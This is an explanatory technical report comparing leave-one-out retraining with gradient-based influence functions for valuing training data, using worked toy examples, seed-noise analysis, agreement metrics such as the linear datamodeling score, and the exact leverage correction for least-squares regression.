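# Leave-one-out and gradient-based values of training data: how they are computed and where they disagree

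## What it means to value a training example

Data valuation, or training data attribution, assigns each example in a machine-learning dataset a number for its contribution to the trained model. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, describes the goal as finding the causal effect of each training item on some behaviour of the model. The obvious way to find that effect is to retrain the model without the item and compare the two models. Repeating this for tens of thousands or billions of examples takes far too long, so many methods estimate the result of retraining from gradients, which training computes anyway. The two approaches can give very different numbers for the same example, occasionally with opposite signs.

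People use these values for several purposes, which have different requirements. An engineer debugging a model starts from one bad output and looks for the few examples that led to it, while a team selecting data cares about overall performance. Machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain records, requires predicting what a model retrained without them would do. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, group unlearning with interpretability for this reason. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, mention pricing in data markets and assigning responsibility for high-stakes decisions, and *Traceprop* (2026) adds copyright and privacy analysis. Debugging may need only a correct ordering of the top few examples, but a payment also depends on the size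 of each value.

### A model with one parameter

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns, such as five deliveries that took 8, 12, 16, 20 and 44 minutes. The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. A neural network can have billions of them, but the model here has one, θ, which is its prediction for every delivery. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, predicting 20 for the 44-minute delivery gives a loss of 24² = 576. The goal of training is to find the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set. For squared error, the best single number is the mean, which is 20 minutes here.

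The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. At θ = 18 the slope of the average training loss is −4, so raising θ lowers the loss. At θ = 20 the slope is zero because the gradients of the five examples cancel out. The 8-minute delivery alone has a gradient of +24 there, and the 44-minute delivery has −48. Gradient-based valuation uses these individual gradients.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves. With one parameter, it is a single number, here 2. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a single example can shift the minimum.

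The last component is the utility, the number used to judge the trained model. It could be the model's accuracy on held-out validation data, or its loss on a test case, negated so that higher is better.

### The leave-one-out value

Write u(D) for the utility of the model after training on the dataset D. The leave-one-out value of an example z is

$$v(z) = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{z\}),$$

the utility with everything present minus the utility after retraining without z. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, use this form with test accuracy as the utility, and Jia, Wu and colleagues, in *Scalability vs. Utility*, use it with validation accuracy.

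Suppose we want to know how the prediction for a sixth delivery, which took 19 minutes, depends on the training data. Such a test case is called a query. The full model predicts 20, for a loss of 1. Removing the 8-minute delivery raises the mean to 23 and the loss to 16, so that delivery has a value of +15. Removing the 44-minute delivery lowers the mean to 14 and raises the loss to 25, for a value of +24. The 44-minute delivery is an outlier, but it is the most valuable of the five examples because the other four would put the prediction too low.

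The sign of the value can reverse with a different query. For a delivery of 12 minutes, the full model has a loss of 64, and dropping the 44-minute example cuts it to 4, so the example's value is −60. If the utility is minus the average loss over both queries, the example's value is −18. These calculations illustrate the two main uses of the leave-one-out value, which are easy to confuse. The first is to trace the model's behavior on a single query back to the training data, and the second is to measure an example's effect on overall validation performance. An example can greatly improve the prediction for one query and still make overall performance worse. The value also depends on the rest of the dataset, on the training procedure and, for neural networks, on the random seed.

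Papers differ on whether a helpful example gets a positive or a negative value. In this report, a positive value means that the example helps, so removing it raises the loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) follows the same convention and gives the usual names, proponents for helpful examples and opponents for harmful ones. Fu and colleagues subtract the loss without the example from the loss with it, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines influence as the change in test loss as the example gains weight, which is also negative for a helpful example. Comparing rankings from two papers therefore requires checking their sign conventions first.

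The leave-one-out value considers a single situation, the one in which all the other examples are present. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over every situation the example could join:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[u(S \cup \{z\}) - u(S)\big].$$

For each subset S of the other examples, the bracketed term is the gain from adding z to S, and the weights give every subset size equal total weight. With n examples there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such subsets for each z, so exact calculation by retraining is infeasible beyond small datasets. Jia and colleagues describe sampling schemes, but these still require many retrainings. The rest of this report uses the Shapley value only as a contrast, mostly where duplicates make the leave-one-out value misleading.

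### A whole step against a slope

Most of the later disagreements are easier to follow if each example i has a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss in training. A weight of 1 includes the example as usual, and a weight of 0 leaves it out. A dataset is then a list of weights, and the utility is a function of that list. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) and *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) both set the problem up this way. In the 2018 paper, leaving out k examples means setting k weights to 0 and keeping the rest at 1.

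Leave-one-out changes an example's weight from 1 to 0 and compares the utility at the two weights. A gradient method computes the slope of the utility at weight 1 and extrapolates linearly to weight 0. Because the two weights differ by 1, the estimated value equals the slope.

If the 44-minute delivery has weight w, the prediction for the 19-minute query is (56 + 44w)/(4 + w). As w falls from 1 to 0.8, the prediction drops from 20 to 19 and the loss drops from 1 to 0. Below 0.8 the prediction is too low, and the loss rises to 25 at w = 0. The delivery's leave-one-out value is therefore 25 − 1 = +24. The gradient-based value uses the slope of the loss at w = 1, which is 9.6. Extending a straight line with that slope to w = 0 gives a value of −9.6 and a loss of 1 − 9.6 = −8.6, which is impossible for a squared error.

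| Delivery (minutes) | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out value | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23 | +15 | +4.8 |
| 12 | 22 | +8 | +3.2 |
| 16 | 21 | +3 | +1.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | 14 | +24 | −9.6 |

The influence function gives the same estimates without any explicit weights. In Koh and Liang's version, removing one of n examples amounts to changing its weight in the average loss by −1/n, and the estimated value is

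$$v(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\text{query})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the query or on the example, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Reading from the right: the 44-minute delivery has a gradient of −48. Dividing by the Hessian, 2, and by n = 5 gives the estimated movement of the parameter on removal, −4.8. Multiplying by the query's gradient, which is 2 at θ = 20, gives −9.6.

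The formula makes two approximations. The first estimates how the parameter moves, giving 15.2 where retraining gives 14. The second replaces the curved query loss with a straight line, and it causes most of the error in this example. Plugging 15.2 into the real loss would have given a value of +13.4, which is too small but has the right sign.

Removing one of five examples is a harsh test because it takes away a fifth of the data. If every delivery is repeated a thousand times, removing a single 44-minute delivery now lowers the query loss by about 0.0096, as the slope implies, so the example really is slightly harmful at the margin. Giordano and colleagues proved more generally that, for models at a well-behaved minimum and any fixed number of removed examples, the error in the estimated parameters goes to zero as the dataset grows. Neural networks often violate their conditions, which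 include a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian with a bounded inverse. Ilyas and Engstrom add a requirement on the training procedure, that doubling a small change in a weight should roughly double the change in the output, and they note that many standard training routines do not meet it.

### From the jackknife to neural networks

Refitting with one observation left out is much older than machine learning. Maurice Quenouille introduced the jackknife in 1949, and John Tukey extended and named it in 1958. The jackknife recomputes a statistic with each observation omitted in turn, then pools the results to estimate the statistic's bias and variance, whereas valuation uses each result separately.

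The slope version dates from the 1970s. Giordano and colleagues cite Jaeckel's 1972 work for the infinitesimal jackknife, which replaces the refits with a linear approximation in the weights. Frank Hampel's influence curve of 1974 describes how a statistic responds to a tiny extra amount of data at a given point, and *Concept Influence* (2026) credits him with introducing influence functions to statistics. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit, which combines how badly the model fits the point with the variances of the residuals and the predicted values. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, explained that such diagnostics are needed because a few unusual cases can shape a fitted model more than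 the overall relationship between the variables does.

These statisticians mostly wanted to catch outliers. Koh and Liang used the same mathematics to explain individual predictions, debug models and find errors in datasets, and they made it practical for models whose Hessian is too large to write down. How well it works for these tasks is a separate question from how well it predicts the effect of retraining. Jiang and colleagues benchmarked eleven valuation methods on logistic regressions with 1,000 training examples, after flipping between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels. Leave-one-out values and influence functions were both about as good as random scores at finding the flipped labels. Since the leave-one-out values came from exact retraining, approximating retraining more accurately would not obviously have improved the influence functions' results.

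### Measuring agreement

Spearman correlation, a recurring measure of agreement in this literature, compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items.

In the delivery table, leave-one-out ranks the examples 44, 8, 12, 16, 20, from most to least valuable, while the gradient estimates rank them 8, 12, 16, 20, 44. Four deliveries are off by one rank and the fifth is off by four, so Σd² = 20 and the Spearman correlation is exactly 0. The correlation is this low even though the lists agree on the order of four examples out of five, because one misplacement has a large effect when there are only five items. The measure also ignores magnitude. Without the 44-minute delivery, the correlation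 would be 1, even though the remaining estimates are between a third and a little over half of the true values.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests something broader. Its background is the datamodel of Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, who trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a function that predicts a model's output from a list of zeros and ones recording which examples were present. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the idea into a test for any attribution method:

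1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and recorded outputs, and average it over queries.

The summing in the third step is built into first-order estimates, because they are linear in the weights and so assign a group the sum of its members' effects. Leave-one-out values don't necessarily add up this way. Across the ten ways to keep three of the five deliveries, the gradient estimates and the exact leave-one-out values both reach an LDS of 0.22 when the output is minus the query loss. The leave-one-out values are exact for removing any one delivery but poor at predicting the effect of removing two together, so a low LDS does not prove that a method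 has misjudged the leave-one-out values. The choice of output also matters, since scores for the predicted number itself, instead of its squared error, would reach an LDS of 1 with either method.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports the same limitation on a larger scale. One of its non-additive datamodels had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outcomes when it predicted each subset directly, but an LDS of 0.386 when its predictions were sums of individual scores.

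The LDS has nevertheless become a standard metric, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026). Computing it requires training 100 to 500 models, according to Park and colleagues. It also underestimates a method's accuracy when training is random, because the recorded outputs then contain noise that no attribution method could predict. Vary and colleagues show that, for Pearson correlation, the noise divides the true score by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance caused by the choice of data. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they estimated a median λ of 3.43. With the usual five retrainings per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.77. For the language model BERT on a question-answering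 task, λ was 0.19, and a perfect method would score 0.98. An LDS of 0.7 could therefore be close to the maximum on one benchmark and well below it on another.

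## Leave-one-out by retraining: procedure, cost and noise

Retraining is the most direct way to get a leave-one-out value, and it needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss. For a training set D of n examples, the procedure is:

1. Train a model on all of D and record its utility, u(D).
2. Take out one example, z, train a new model from scratch on the remaining n − 1 with the same settings, and record u(D \ {z}).
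3. Subtract the second utility from the first.
4. Put z back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other example.

Since u(D) is the same in every subtraction, the ranking depends only on the n retrained models. An unusually bad full model lowers every value by the same amount, which can make helpful examples look harmful without changing the ranking.

Step 2 can be done in more than one way when the model is a neural network. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples and update their parameters after each batch. Deleting one example can push all the later ones into different batches, so the comparison also includes the effect of the new batches. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, remove an example by multiplying its loss by zero. The GPT-2 test in *LoRIF* (2026), which took 2,550 training runs to value 50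 examples, deletes the example and reduces its batch from eight examples to seven, so the later batches stay the same.

### The number of training runs

The procedure takes n + 1 training runs, or R(n + 1) with R seeds for each dataset. For a logistic regression on 1,000 examples that trains in a tenth of a second, this takes less than two minutes. For an image classifier that trains in one minute on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, it takes 35 days on one GPU, or nearly six months with five seeds.

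Leave-one-out retraining takes too much computation to be practical for language models. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its largest training set has about 11.4 million examples. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one training run takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or a little over four days on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Retraining once without each of the 11.4 million examples would take the same GPU about 136,000 years.

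### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Even with enough compute for n + 1 runs, the resulting values would usually be poor, because changing the random seed affects a neural network far more than removing one example does. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained the same network 100 times on the same data from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The test accuracy averaged 76.06 per cent and varied by about 0.28 points between runs.

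Suppose that accuracy has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 points between seeds, and that an example is worth 0.001 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.001 points is a tenth of an image, so the effect can only appear as an average over many runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, about 280 times the effect. With R independent runs on each side, the standard error of the difference and the number of runs needed are

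$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{R}}, \qquad R = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\text{SE}^2}.$$

A standard error of 0.0005, half the size of the effect, requires R = 2 × 0.2² / 0.0005² = 320,000 runs with the example and the same number without it. All the examples can share the runs on the full dataset, but each example needs its own 320,000 runs without it. Valuing 50,000 examples this way would take 16 billion runs.

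Nguyen and colleagues measured the problem on 150 handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST and 500 images from CIFAR-10, datasets small enough to leave out every example in turn. They trained a small network from ten seeds with and without each example, kept the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether the change in a query's loss could be distinguished from the noise. The p-value, which is low when it can, averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. Pure noise should average about 0.5, and the CIFAR-10 average is well above that, so the test is probably not well calibrated and the numbers are more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities. Few pairs of training example and query showed a clear and repeatable effect.

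Several later papers include the noise in the definition of the value. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines an expected leave-one-out value, averaged over training randomness, and warns that a stable estimate may take an enormous number of runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that leave-one-out contains a signal that appears only in averages over very many seeds. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test.

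### Pairing runs by seed

The calculation above assumes independent runs. A cheaper design gives both models in a comparison the same seed, so that they start from the same parameters and go through the data in the same order. A lucky seed then raises both accuracies, and much of the luck cancels in the subtraction. If the two accuracies have correlation ρ across seeds, the number of pairs needed is

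$$R = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\text{SE}^2}.$$

If paired runs have a correlation of 0.99, the number of runs needed on each side falls from 320,000 to 3,200. With a correlation of 0.999, it falls to 320. If the runs are uncorrelated, pairing does not reduce the number needed.

The correlation depends on whether training magnifies small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training led the two networks to different regions of low loss, with higher loss along the straight line between their weights. The same change made later did not.

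Removing an example alters the parameters indirectly, as soon as training reaches the example's batch. That happens during the first pass through the data, so for many examples the change comes while training is still unstable. Pairing can therefore fail for a network trained from scratch, even on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly.

Fine-tuning is more promising, because Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But stability varied a lot between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training and using wider or shallower networks also helped, but did not remove the instability near initialisation.

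Nguyen and colleagues tried partial pairing, with the same starting parameters on both sides but random data order. The average p-value fell from 0.331 to 0.025 on the digits, but only from 0.692 to 0.487 on CIFAR-10. Even on the digits, the benefit depended on the model. Adding a third layer to the network raised the average to 0.370, and a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network averaged 0.786.

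### One model or the average model

With the seed and data order fixed, a single pair of runs gives an exact answer for that seed, but another seed may give a different one. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the value is for. Ilyas and Engstrom write f(w) for the output of a model trained with example weights w, and f̂(w) for an attribution method's prediction of that output. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction is

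$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{seed variance}}.$$

The reducible error is the gap between the prediction and the average output, and a better method can close it. The seed variance is the same for every method because it comes from training, not the choice of data. If accuracy varies by 0.2 points between seeds, even a method that predicts the average perfectly will typically miss the result of a single run by about 0.2 points.

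Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the seed variance by making training deterministic and asking how one specific model would have changed. They use this setting for their gradient method, MAGIC. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs these single-model values, which n + 1 retraining runs can provide if the original run is reproducible. A company deciding which data to buy for a future model needs the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that this average can be computed from single-model values over many seeds, though the number of seeds may be very large if training is chaotic.

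### Retraining on ImageNet

Noise in retraining complicated one of the early negative results about influence functions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) trained a ResNet-50 network on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet and picked two test images at random. For each test image, they chose the 50 training images with the highest influence scores and retrained the network without each one in turn. To save time, they started from the trained parameters, as Koh and Liang had, and made two more passes through the data, which took about 5 per cent of the original training time. The correlations between the influence scores and the retrained values were below 0.15 for both test images.

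The retrained values themselves varied a lot. As a check, Basu and colleagues gave the original model the same two extra passes without removing anything. The share of test images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses barely changed, from 92.302 to 92.336 per cent. But the loss on one of the two chosen images fell by 0.679, and on the other it rose by 0.066.

A shift shared by all 50 retrained models would not affect their ranking. But if the loss on one image can still move this much, small differences between the runs could easily outweigh the effect of removing one of 1.2 million photographs. So we can't tell from the low correlations how much of the disagreement came from the influence scores and how much from the retrained values. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead, since a group has a larger effect. The result is now mostly of historical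 interest, because more recent tests either average over many seeds or fix the seed.

### Using every model for every example

Leave-one-out makes poor use of its training runs, since each retrained model provides information about only one example. Feldman and Zhang train on random subsets instead, so that every model contributes to the value of every example:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing 70 per cent of the examples.
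2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Record which queries each model classifies correctly.
4. For a training example z, separate the models that had z in their subset from those that did not.
5. For each query, take the share of correct answers among the models with z and subtract the share among the models without it.

Of the 4,000 models trained for CIFAR-100, about 2,800 had any given example in their training set and 1,200 didn't. The seeds and the rest of the data vary at random in both groups, so their effects tend to average out. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between the groups is at most about 1.7 percentage points. The same models can be used for every training example and every query.

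Feldman and Zhang calculate that direct leave-one-out takes on the order of n/σ² training runs to estimate the values of all n examples, each with a standard deviation of σ. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, this is millions of runs. Their error bound for the subset method guarantees the same precision with about 480 runs.

To test how repeatable the values were, they ran the whole procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. They looked for pairs in which a memorised training example raised the chance of correctly classifying a query of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The two runs found 1,095 and 1,062 such pairs, and about 82 per cent of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other.

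These pairs are much easier to detect than the example worth 0.001 points of accuracy, mainly because the utility is accuracy on a single query rather than on the whole test set. A gain of 15 percentage points on one query out of 10,000 adds only 0.0015 points to overall accuracy. If overall accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds, measuring that gain with a standard error half its size takes about 140,000 independent runs with the training example and as many without it. Measuring the gain on the query itself with the same relative precision takes only about 90 runs of each kind. Many examples that seem to have no influence on overall accuracy may therefore strongly influence a very small number of queries.

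Even when models are reused, estimates of an example's effect on overall accuracy are too noisy. The accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 CIFAR-100 models had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the standard error of an example's effect is about 0.01 points, ten times the effect in the earlier calculation. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 points would take about 1.7 million models, which is far fewer than 16 billion but still impractical.

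The subset method also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out, namely the average effect of adding z to a random set of other examples a little under 70 per cent of the full size. Models trained on less data are less accurate, averaging 72.3 per cent instead of 76.06, and an example that is redundant in the full dataset may affect them. If z has one exact copy, removing z from the full data changes little. But the copy is missing from about 30 per cent of the subsets that contain z, and there the measured effect of z includes what the model would otherwise have learned from the copy. Larger subsets bring the measure closer to leave-one-out, but they leave fewer models trained without z for the comparison.

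Feldman and Zhang also tried to speed up each run by training the full network once and then refitting only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it missed most of the effect of removing examples. With full retraining, 18,099 training examples were at least 25 percentage points more likely to get the right label when they were in the training data, compared with only 38 when just the last layer was refitted. The earlier layers had already learned from all the examples, so refitting the last layer did not fully remove the influence of those left out.

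### How noise scrambles rankings

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) tested how stable rankings by overall accuracy are when the seed changes. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, flipped 10 per cent of the labels, and calculated leave-one-out and Shapley values five times with different seeds. Each calculation had a budget of 50,000 training runs, or about 25 for each dataset that leave-one-out requires. The average Spearman correlation between the five rankings was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. For both kinds of value and every k up to 50, fewer than 10 per cent of the images in the top k per cent stayed there in all five rankings. With random rankings, about 6 per cent of the top half would stay there.

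They recommend the Banzhaf value, another idea from cooperative game theory, which averages an example's contribution over all subsets of the other examples with equal weight:

$$\beta(z) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \big[u(S \cup \{z\}) - u(S)\big].$$

Their estimator works much like Feldman and Zhang's, except that each example has a 50 per cent chance of being in each subset. When Feldman and Zhang's method uses 50 per cent subsets, it is closer to the Banzhaf value than to the Shapley value, which they compare it to, because almost all subsets of a large dataset contain about half of the examples.

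The average correlation between seeds was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Some of this stability probably comes from the design of the test. The five calculations used the same random subsets and differed only in the training seeds, so any luck in the draw of the subsets would affect all five rankings in the same way.

Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf value is the most robust of the semivalues, a family of weighted averages that includes leave-one-out and the Shapley value. They consider pairs of examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that can reverse the order of such a pair, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 2ⁿ subsets. It is τ for leave-one-out and τ·2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value. Despite the exponential factor, the guarantee for the Banzhaf value covers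 errors of only up to about τ/2 in each utility, because an error of size s in every utility adds up to s·2^(n/2) by the same measure.

More stable rankings were not always more useful. Wang and Jia looked for flipped labels among the 10 per cent of examples with the lowest values, and scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value scored 0.22, the Shapley value 0.152 and leave-one-out 0.086, while random guessing would score about 0.1. On a fraud-detection dataset with 200 examples, the Shapley value scored 0.65 and the Banzhaf value 0.47.

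### Many values from few measurements

Reusing models still requires many training runs. Dagli and colleagues try to recover the values of millions of examples from about a thousand measurements. For a given query, their method, STRIDE, starts from the equation

$$y \approx Mw,$$

where y lists the effects of K subsets on the query's loss, w lists the unknown values of the n examples, and M is a table of zeros and ones that records which examples are in which subsets. With K = 1,000 and n = 11.4 million, infinitely many sets of values fit the measurements. STRIDE narrows them down by assuming that only a few training examples matter for any one query. It chooses the w that minimises

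$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Mw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The second term is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, and it favours solutions in which most entries are exactly zero.

A simple case shows why so few measurements can be enough. Suppose 1,000 examples are numbered in binary, which takes ten digits, and subset j contains every example whose jth digit is 1. If only one example affects the query, its number has a 1 in exactly the digits whose subsets show an effect, so ten measurements identify it. With k influential examples among n, the number of measurements grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 50 influential examples out of 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is about 617, but the theory does not specify the constant of proportionality.

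Retraining a language model 1,000 times would still be very expensive, and every measurement would contain seed noise. STRIDE simulates retraining instead. It leaves the trained model unchanged and, for each subset, learns a small adjustment to the model's outputs that is calculated from the model's internal activations. The training objective favours adjustments that improve predictions on the subset's own examples, leave other predictions unchanged, and have effects that add up across subsets. The change in the query's loss under each adjustment is one entry of y.

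The simulation takes only 9.9 hours for the model with 1.38 billion parameters, but its connection to leave-one-out is indirect because the adjustments imitate training on a subset, whereas leave-one-out removes one example. The objective also encourages the additivity that the equation assumes, so a good fit to the simulated effects is weak evidence that the effects of real retraining are additive.

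Dagli and colleagues checked STRIDE's values against models retrained on 256 subsets of the training data, at four model sizes from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE's linear datamodeling score was between 0.158 and 0.179. AirRep, a method based on learned text representations, scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models and was too slow to run on the largest. LoGRA, which uses gradients, scored between 0.113 and 0.127. In tests on fine-tuned models, AirRep beat STRIDE on two of the four datasets.

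All of these scores are low, although seed noise may account for part of that. The assumption that few examples matter also limits how the values can be used. They suit a search for the few documents behind one output, but they would be a poor basis for paying millions of contributors whose small effects add up to a large total.

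## Linear and logistic regression: where the gradient estimate can be checked exactly

Linear and logistic regression allow a clean test of the gradient estimate because their losses are convex (they never curve downwards) and, with enough data or a little regularisation, have a single minimum. An optimiser run to convergence reaches that minimum from any starting point, so the random seed doesn't affect the result. Any gap between the influence function's estimate and the result of retraining must then come from the influence function. For linear regression, there is also a formula for the retrained model.

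### Deriving the influence function

With a weight wᵢ on each example, as before, let θ(w) be the parameters that minimise the weighted sum of the losses ℓᵢ. At the minimum, the weighted gradients cancel out:

$$\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta(w)) = 0.$$

This is true for every choice of weights, so the sum must stay at zero when one weight, wⱼ, changes. Changing wⱼ affects the sum in two ways. It adds or removes some of example j's gradient, and it moves the minimum, which alters every gradient in the sum. Differentiating with respect to wⱼ gives one term for each effect:

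$$\nabla \ell_j(\theta) + \Big[\sum_i w_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\theta)\Big] \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_j} = 0.$$

With all weights at 1, the bracket is the Hessian H of the summed loss. Writing gⱼ for the example's gradient, the solution is ∂θ/∂wⱼ = −H⁻¹gⱼ. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\theta_{-j} - \theta \approx H^{-1} g_j.$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of the query's loss gives an estimate of the leave-one-out value. The estimate is the same as in the delivery example, but without the factor 1/n, because H is now the Hessian of the sum rather than the average.

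In logistic regression, the model predicts the probability p that the label y is 1. The gradient for an example with features x is (p − y)x, and the Hessian is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training set. An example therefore has a large estimated influence if the model fits it badly, or if its features point in a direction where the rest of the data vary little.

Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and showed that both parts of the formula matter by leaving them out. Without the factor for how badly the model fits each example, the formula overestimated the influence of many images. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore overlap. With the full formula, many training 7s turned out to be harmful.

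They also compared the estimates with the results of retraining, using logistic regression on all ten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This was a favourable test, since the training set had 55,000 images, about 70 for every pixel.

### The exact answer for least squares

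Linear regression predicts xᵀθ and minimises the sum of squared errors. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ be the residual of example i under the fitted model, and let N be the sum of xxᵀ over the training set. If we take half the squared error as the loss, which leaves the best θ unchanged, the gradient for example i is −xᵢeᵢ and the Hessian of the total loss is N. The influence estimate of the change in θ when example i is removed is therefore −N⁻¹xᵢeᵢ.

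For the exact change, start from the equation that the full model satisfies, Nθ = Σxy. The model without example i satisfies the same equation with that example's terms missing:

$$(N - x_i x_i^\top)\,\theta_{-i} = \sum_{j} x_j y_j - x_i y_i.$$

Subtracting (N − xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ from both sides leaves

$$(N - x_i x_i^\top)(\theta_{-i} - \theta) = -x_i e_i.$$

To solve this, try a multiple of N⁻¹xᵢ. Multiplying N⁻¹xᵢ by the matrix on the left gives xᵢ − xᵢ(xᵢᵀN⁻¹xᵢ), which is just (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, where hᵢ = xᵢᵀN⁻¹xᵢ. The solution is

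$$\theta_{-i} - \theta = \frac{-N^{-1} x_i e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

The numerator is the influence estimate, so the exact change is that estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. Here hᵢ is the example's leverage, the amount by which the model's prediction at xᵢ rises if the label yᵢ rises by 1. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters.

In the delivery example, each of the five deliveries had a leverage of 1/5. For the 44-minute delivery, dividing the estimated change of −4.8 by 0.8 gives −6, exactly the change from 20 to 14 that retraining produced.

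Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that statisticians have known this formula since the 1970s, yet machine-learning papers often describe influence functions as accurate for linear models, which is true only for examples with low leverage. The correction can reverse the order of the estimated parameter changes unless all leverages are equal, as in the delivery example, where it multiplies every estimate by the same number.

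### Four points and a reversed ranking

As an example, we fit the model y = θx, a line through the origin, to four training points: (1, 1), (1, 1.2), (1, 0.8) and (4, 4.4). The sum of x² is 1 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 19, and the sum of xy is 1 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 17.6 = 20.6, so the fitted slope is 20.6/19 = 1.0842. The leverage of each point is x²/19.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate of the change in θ | Exact change in θ |
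|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.0842 | 1/19 | +0.0044 | +0.0047 |
| (1, 1.2) | +0.1158 | 1/19 | −0.0061 | −0.0064 |
| (1, 0.8) | −0.2842 | 1/19 | +0.0150 | +0.0158 |
| (4, 4.4) | +0.0632 | 16/19 | −0.0133 | −0.0842 |

The third point has the largest influence estimate in magnitude and the fourth has the second largest, but refitting reverses their order. Removing the third point gives a slope of 19.8/18 = 1.1, a change of +0.0158. Removing the fourth gives a slope of 3/3 = 1, a change of −0.0842, which is more than five times as large. The estimate for the fourth point was too small by a factor of 19/3, or about 6.3.

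The fourth point has the smallest residual of the four because it pulls the line towards itself. The full model misses it by 0.0632, but a model fitted without it predicts 4 and misses by 0.4. The influence estimate multiplies x by the full model's small residual, so it understates the point's effect on the fit.

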